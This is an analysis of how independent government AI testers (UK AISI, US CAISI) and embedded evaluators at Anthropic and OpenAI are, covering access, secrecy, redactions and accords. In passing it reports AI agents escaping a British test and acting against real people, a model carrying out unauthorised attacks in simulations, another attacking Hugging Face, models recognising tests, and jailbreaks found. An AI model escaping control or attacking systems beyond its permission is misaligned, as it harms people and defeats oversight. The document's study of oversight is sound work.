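There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of something AISI or CAISI found. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview does not count, because the company attributed it to its own concerns about hacking and announced it six days before AISI published its evaluation. Delays may have happened in private, or developers may have been able to fix every serious problem in time. The institutes' advice may also have little influence on developers when a delay would be expensive.

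### The case for working closely

AISI defends its cooperation with developers as a way to get results it otherwise could not. Without that cooperation, testers would have to wait for a model's release and use the same version as ordinary customers. They could not switch off the model's safeguards to see what it can do, or warn the developer before the public is at risk.

Beaumont reports that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, by working with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. A tester that published every weakness without first warning the developer might look more independent but leave users less safe.

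This is a good argument for cooperation, but a weaker one for letting the companies decide how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors in other industries also feel pressure to please the firms they examine. Those industries limit that pressure with compulsory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight, so auditors can work closely with firms without depending on their goodwill. In making her own case for a public institute, Leung told TIME that decisions about powerful AI need to come from outside the organisations developing it. An outside body has less influence over those decisions if the developers choose what it sees.

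UK AISI has written that outside evaluations gain legitimacy from "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", including in the choice of which risks to test. AISI meets much of this standard, since it has public funding, chooses its own subjects and has a chair who sold his shares. Its largest remaining conflict is that it relies on developers giving it access voluntarily, which it cannot change without help from Parliament.

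Ministers have so far preferred to keep the arrangement voluntary. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether UK AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In 2026 Narayan was a little more open to regulation, saying the government would look at it if it seemed a better way to secure testing before release.

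## How much do governments decide what is tested and published?

AISI and CAISI are both part of government, so ministers and senior officials can decide who leads them, which models they test and what they publish. American companies make most of the leading closed models, so AISI also depends on the US government, which can ask those companies to withhold a model from British testers.

It did so in September 2026, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that AISI had regained its access. In June, President Trump had also put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling. By early November, the administration had not published its rules for reviewing those models. There is less evidence that the British government controls AISI's findings, though AISI keeps enough of its work private that outsiders cannot rule it out.

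### The order of June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had considered a 90-day review period, but the final order cut it to 30 days, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

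Trump signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), on 2 June. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments also had to work with developers to design a framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next.

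Participation is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance approval for a new model. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much official machinery it creates. The Mondaq article suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

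Events that summer support the lawyers' suspicion. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models until the end of June. The controls were separate from the voluntary framework, which did not yet exist. But any developer thinking of declining a review now knew that the government could, in effect, take a product off the market within days.

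In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both lists now needed government approval. The White House still described participation as voluntary. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, which is weak evidence that officials were giving orders. But the government does have some influence over the lists, because the June order calls for officials and developers to choose partners together.

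In the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before it goes on sale. News reports are also imprecise about this timing. Mitchell describes a review before release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before models reach the public.

The difference affects how much time later testers have before a model goes on sale. Suppose a company gives US agencies a model on 1 March, gives it to trusted partners on 31 March and puts it on sale on 7 April. An outside tester that receives it with the partners has one week. By AISI's estimates, that is enough for automated tests but not for full expert testing. The order does not say whether an allied government's testers count as trusted partners.

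### Who runs the American tests?

The order never names CAISI. It gives the main roles to other bodies:

| Body | Role under the June order |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps lead the work on the tests and the framework; its director decides when a model counts as covered |
| Treasury, and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Lead the work with the NSA; CISA's director also advises on which models are covered |
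| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Advises on the tests, the framework and which models are covered |
| NIST, CAISI's parent body | Advises on the tests and the framework; not listed among the advisers on which models are covered |

The NSA is well qualified for this work because its staff know methods of attack that no public test includes. But it also collects intelligence from foreign computer systems, so it may see a model's ability to find flaws as useful as well as dangerous, and it could prefer to keep some results secret. The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse, which the NSA helps to set up, to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

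CAISI still has a large role. The order's testing process covers only hacking, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, and some of its agreements with developers allow classified tests. But government testers have published more on hacking than on any other subject, and the most important American results on it may now come from a process designed to be secret.

The Commerce Department also changed its choice of director for CAISI while officials were working on the framework. In April 2026, it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. While Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A Commerce official said the department had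 decided to move in a different direction.

Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July, less than two weeks before the framework was due. MeriTalk reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director. In September, ANSI (2026), which coordinates technical standards in the United States, noted that Raman was still leading both organisations.

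The changes make CAISI look weak inside the government. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time than a permanent head to argue with the White House or the NSA about what to test and publish. But none of this is evidence that anyone interfered with a test result, and choosing Fall over Burns avoided a possible conflict of interest, since Burns had worked for two of the companies that CAISI tests.

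Part of CAISI's work on standards may also move elsewhere. In October, the White House launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out its accord with six AI developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). CAISI has continued to publish guidance on methods, including NIST's November draft on uplift studies.

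### The framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework, but did not release it or disclose how it would measure models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public.

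By then Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption.

The government responded quickly at first and had released 132 pages of records by 15 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Despite an agreement that Protect Democracy and the government reached in September, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still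 secret at the beginning of November.

Some of the affected companies seem to know little more than the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand among companies to become trusted partners and confusion about how the programme works.

The government has good reason to classify the hacking tests. They might reveal weaknesses in real systems or methods that US agencies use, and developers could train their models on any tasks that became public. These reasons hardly apply to the framework. According to the order, it governs how a developer submits a model, how long the government has it and who gets it next, and an attacker would gain little from knowing this.

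Publishing the rules would let outsiders check whether officials treat a favoured company's model the same as a rival's. No public document shows favouritism, but the withheld ones might show it or help rule it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the June order, argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces purely on "institutional faith". The same objection applies to a secret review of the models.

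### Why AISI lost access to American models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and life sciences, two of AISI's main subjects. It offered the model only to approved organisations, so AISI could not test it as an ordinary customer either.

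On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly notes.

Each side gave a different account of the matter, or none:

- **The White House.** A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make US systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
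- **Anthropic.** Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. It declined to comment to Politico.
- **OpenAI.** It declined to comment to Bloomberg.
- **The British government.** The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". An unnamed British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

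Anthropic's statement suggests that it was following the US government's wishes, but the company did not say so directly, so some reports presented the decision as Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" the model and described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

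The White House's security argument is reasonable for a model that can quickly find software flaws, because defenders need time to fix them before many people have the model. But it is a better argument for delaying a wide release than for keeping the model from a small team of testers in an allied government. AISI's incident in July, in which agents escaped a British test and acted against real people, gave Washington a more specific reason to worry, but the official's quoted comments did not mention it.

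The claim of a standing policy is also hard to check. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release on 3 September, three weeks before Politico's report. The test fits the policy only if US agencies had already reviewed Astra.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to Butcher's (2026) summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, which includes no White House explanation for the reversal. Butcher describes the original message to the companies as an order, while Stan describes it as a request. Without its text, outsiders cannot tell how free the companies were to refuse.

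AISI's later work supports the report that access had resumed. Its analysis of the July attack, published on 23 October, includes 300 runs of Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale. The dispute also did not stop AISI from publishing unwelcome results about American models. On 28 September, while the restrictions were still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

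AISI regained access because a minister intervened, so being part of government helped it here. But the dispute also showed that its access depends on relations between London and Washington as well as on the companies' goodwill. The two governments disagree about regulation. The Guardian and The Telegraph reported that Narayan was about to give a speech saying AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely do so. Butcher mentions no written guarantee, so Washington could presumably withdraw access again.

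### What the British government controls

The British government has more direct power over AISI than the US government does. Ministers set the institute's remit and budget, and in 2025 they removed bias and freedom of speech from the topics it works on. They can also speak for it. When reporters asked about Mythos 5.1, the comment Jones published came from the Cabinet Office.

There is no public sign that ministers have suppressed or altered an AISI result. The strongest evidence against such control is the institute's report on the July incident. It described how a British government body had let dangerous agents reach the public internet, and gave more detail than a government concerned only with its reputation would have wanted.

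Pressure could also make findings more alarming. On 30 November 2026, the day Andy Burnham called for international agreement on human control of AI, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The letter lets outsiders see some of what AISI tells ministers. But a prime minister campaigning for international rules can make better use of alarming results than reassuring ones, and AISI's staff know this. The best protection would be for AISI to commit to publishing a result before anyone knows whether it will help the government.

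### Why are CAISI's published tests mostly of Chinese models?

CAISI has published only some of its evaluations, and the detailed ones from 2025 and 2026 were mostly of Chinese open-weight models. It might have published more detail about these models because of the risks they pose, because it has to keep its findings about American models confidential, or because it wants to help American companies compete.

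#### Risk

Open-weight models are hard to control after release, so governments and companies need to know how capable they are. Chinese developers do not submit their models to CAISI before release, which leaves the public with little besides the developers' own figures. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed why outside checks matter. It placed the model much further behind the leading American models than DeepSeek's own figures did.

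Risk is a good explanation for testing how well GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can hack, but not for much of the DeepSeek report. Only one of that report's nine benchmarks measures hacking, three measure mathematics, and none directly measures help with biological or chemical weapons. If CAISI chose what to publish by danger alone, the most capable American models would also feature heavily, since they are months ahead of the Chinese ones at hacking.

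#### Secrecy

CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers may limit what it can say about American models. The June order also makes the government's early access to covered models subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. By contrast, CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers without the company's help, so it had no confidentiality commitments to the company.

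This best explains why CAISI has published far fewer tests than it has done. But the secrecy is partly a choice. In 2024, under the previous administration, the centre published joint reports with AISI on two American models that it had tested under voluntary agreements. AISI still publishes named results on American models under its own voluntary arrangements. Companies can therefore accept publication on at least some terms, and a US government that wanted to publish more could ask for this when it negotiates access.

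#### Trade policy

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The department promotes American business, and it helped prompt the June export controls by raising concerns about the safeguards on Anthropic's models. CAISI's official tasks include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and defending US interests against foreign regulation. A report that a Chinese model is months behind can help American companies sell their products abroad, whatever CAISI's staff intended.

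The DeepSeek report includes a cost comparison that would interest a customer more than a security official. CAISI looked for American models with similar performance and a similar price, and found only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared what the two models cost to run on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and across all seven its costs ranged from 53% below those of GPT-5.4 mini to 41% above.

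That result also counts against the idea that CAISI was producing propaganda, since an office concerned only with promoting American products would be unlikely to report that a Chinese one was cheaper. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model properly. Trade policy may well influence which models CAISI writes about and which questions it asks, but there is little sign that it has distorted the scores.

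#### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations are probably partly true. Secrecy best explains why the American results are missing, CAISI's official task of comparing the two countries explains the material on mathematics and prices, and risk explains the close attention to hacking.

Publishing more would help show whether secrecy or trade policy explains why closed American models are missing from CAISI's published evaluations. CAISI could start with a list of every model it has tested. It could also publish a full evaluation of an American open-weight model, which it can do without permission. If it examined American open-weight models as often and as closely as Chinese ones, secrecy would be enough to explain the absence of closed American models. Otherwise, trade policy would be the more likely reason.

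## What arrangements would make evaluation more independent?

Both institutes rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased closed models. By late 2026, governments, companies and private evaluators had proposed several ways to reduce this dependence: a legal duty on developers to accept evaluation, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, common conditions for those evaluators, and a voluntary accord among the companies.

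Of these arrangements, only a legal duty to provide access can stop a developer from withdrawing it after an unwelcome result. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may learn much more than government testers, but the companies decide what those evaluators can see and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who controls publication? | What follows from a bad result? |
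|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's current tests | The government | The government | None | AISI, on terms that are mostly secret | AISI warns the developer and ministers |
| Tests by the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The EU | A legal right, backed by fines | The AI Office, within confidentiality rules | The EU can order changes or restrict the model |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR says it takes no money from leading developers | Employee-like, while Anthropic allows it | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Publicity |
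| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and records for six weeks | Transluce, after redactions, and only on released models | A board committee gets the full report |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |

### A legal duty to allow testing

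The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can do this when a developer's documents leave it unclear whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's enforcement powers are a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

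Developers still do most of the testing under the Act. A voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply, also calls for qualified outside evaluators, whom the developer chooses. The developer can skip this step if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access under the code, but developers and evaluators could disagree about how much that is. The AI Office is also looking at evaluators who work inside companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject.

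A company can avoid much of this by keeping a model out of Europe, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1. The Act may not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

Britain has no comparable law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, as Butcher reports. The proposed agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, would cover independent checks on AI.

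In October, ministers were also preparing changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Butcher, companies that run critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related breaches. Butcher mentions no duty on developers to let anyone test a model.

Britain could reasonably seek an international agreement before passing a law. A developer might withhold a model from Britain to avoid a British law, and no British law could stop the US government from asking American companies to keep their models at home, as it did in September. An agreement that included the United States could address both problems. However, Trump prefers self-regulation, so such an agreement may come late or be weak.

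Britain could make some changes now. For instance, Parliament could require companies to disclose when they refuse an AISI test. This would not guarantee access, but it would make refusals public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have argued for some time that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation gives three reasons:

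- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.
- The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- Models increasingly recognise tests.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But AISI's experience supports the argument. A lack of information about Mythos 5's training hampered AISI's study of the model's conduct in July, and an evaluator inside Anthropic might be able to get that information.

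#### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had begun work, with company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

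*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to the assessment, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

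METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. This matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

These terms are still better than the ones METR accepted earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

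METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic over the company's August risk report, which covered the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so this was an awkward time for an outsider to question its judgement. The review is good evidence that METR can disagree with its host in public, though a finding that Anthropic's models were dangerous would have been a harder test.

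The comparison with bank supervisors is weaker than Amodei suggests, because a supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR's authority comes from Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take back any power METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement. The publication rights are stronger than the essay might have led readers to expect, but nothing Anthropic has announced gives METR a legal right to stay.

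The blogger and researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points to a different model for embedded evaluation, the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the United States, these inspectors have offices at the plant but work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. The plants' owners pay most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or remove the inspectors. METR, by contrast, takes no money from Anthropic but needs the company's permission to be there.

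#### OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

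Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a model's training. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so an unreasonable refusal may embarrass OpenAI.

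Transluce retains editorial control of its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, so the public would not see its most worrying evidence if it came from one of those models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

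Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on several studies of the same subject, so it knows the systems well but is also assessing a regular research partner.

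The pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than his pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the company means to keep that promise.

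### Common conditions for evaluators

If each company negotiates privately with each evaluator, a company can favour the evaluators who ask for the least. Common conditions make this harder if evaluators refuse to work without them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to set such conditions through a standard called AEF-1, published in December 2025, and an open letter on embedded evaluators, published on 18 September 2026. The letter's signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, as well as many people who run evaluation organisations.

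The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five main demands:

1. Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, methods and terms. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
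4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

OpenAI's pilot partly meets the second condition because it involves four organisations. It fails the fifth, and its ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the third. Anthropic comes closer on access. Its reason for the November redactions might count as protecting intellectual property, but the redactions removed most of the best evidence, which shows how much a company can withhold under an exception that sounds narrow.

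#### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The letter's first condition does not cover many of the ties between evaluators and companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from leading developers. Companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that former employees are well qualified to judge the models.

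Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the problem is the field's structure, not anyone's conduct. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same relationship with their environmental inspectors. The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but a shared donor is much weaker evidence of bias than a direct payment, and he does not show that any of these ties changed a finding.

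People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which is about 19 pages long. His reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), goes through the gaps he found in AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the AEF-1 question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company they are assessing or a direct competitor. Someone who had just left the company, or had a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 question. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR does not appear to have hidden it. But in another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI worked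 on a METR report that covered the company, and Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist did not mention this past employment.

Rules for financial auditors cover such moves. In the United States, an audit firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. OpenAI's programme also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and AEF-1 could add a similar rule fairly easily.

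AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the work proceed. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would raise the same problem. Rivals have the expertise, but they also have a reason to exaggerate faults and could learn trade secrets.

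Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure would help, but it would do less to address his other main complaint, that AEF-1 cannot remove the pressure on evaluators who want future access. That pressure would ease if the law guaranteed access or if someone other than the AI company chose the evaluator.

Changing who pays for evaluations would reduce only evaluators' financial dependence. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital. Evaluators would then rely less on any one company, but they might still hesitate to offend the industry, because the Forum is the developers' own industry body. A compulsory levy that a public body collects and spends, as in nuclear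 regulation, would protect their independence better.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

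- internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems they should not
- an internal team that makes sure those checks work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

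The four layers closely resemble the way a large company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Financial audit shows that this can work even when the company pays the auditor. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit and penalizes auditors who break the independence rules. The accord has a similar structure but does not impose those legal duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that even the best outside assessments of AI use less non-public information than audits in established industries do. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so that a company could not describe a brief review as a full audit.

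The accord may still have had some effect, but it probably did not cause Anthropic and OpenAI to use embedded evaluators. Both have linked their evaluators to it, though they had promised them more than two weeks before the signing. The accord might matter more for signatories that had promised less, if they are willing to publish who their outside evaluator is and on what terms it works.

### Who acts on a bad result?

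METR could publish its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, but it could not make Anthropic act on it. The OpenAI evaluators can take their concerns to a board committee, which has more influence but is itself responsible for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), law professor Evelyn Aswad also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

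Insurance could give poor evaluation results consequences without a regulator. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot easily cover catastrophic AI risks currently because they have no trusted outside assessment. If they had one, a developer with poor results might have to pay more for insurance or go without it. That would give the developer a reason to fix problems, but also to look for a lenient evaluator, so insurers would need to choose or approve the evaluators.

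The EU's AI Office can order changes, but it would have to understand the evidence first, and embedded evaluators are better placed to find that evidence. A law could combine these strengths by requiring each leading developer to admit evaluators selected by a public body, and by giving that body the evaluators' unredacted reports. Anthropic's November redactions show why this would be useful. Its concern about helping rival developers is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator or from AISI. Because the public would have to trust the government with the full report, the law would also need to let evaluators publish their main conclusions without a minister's approval.
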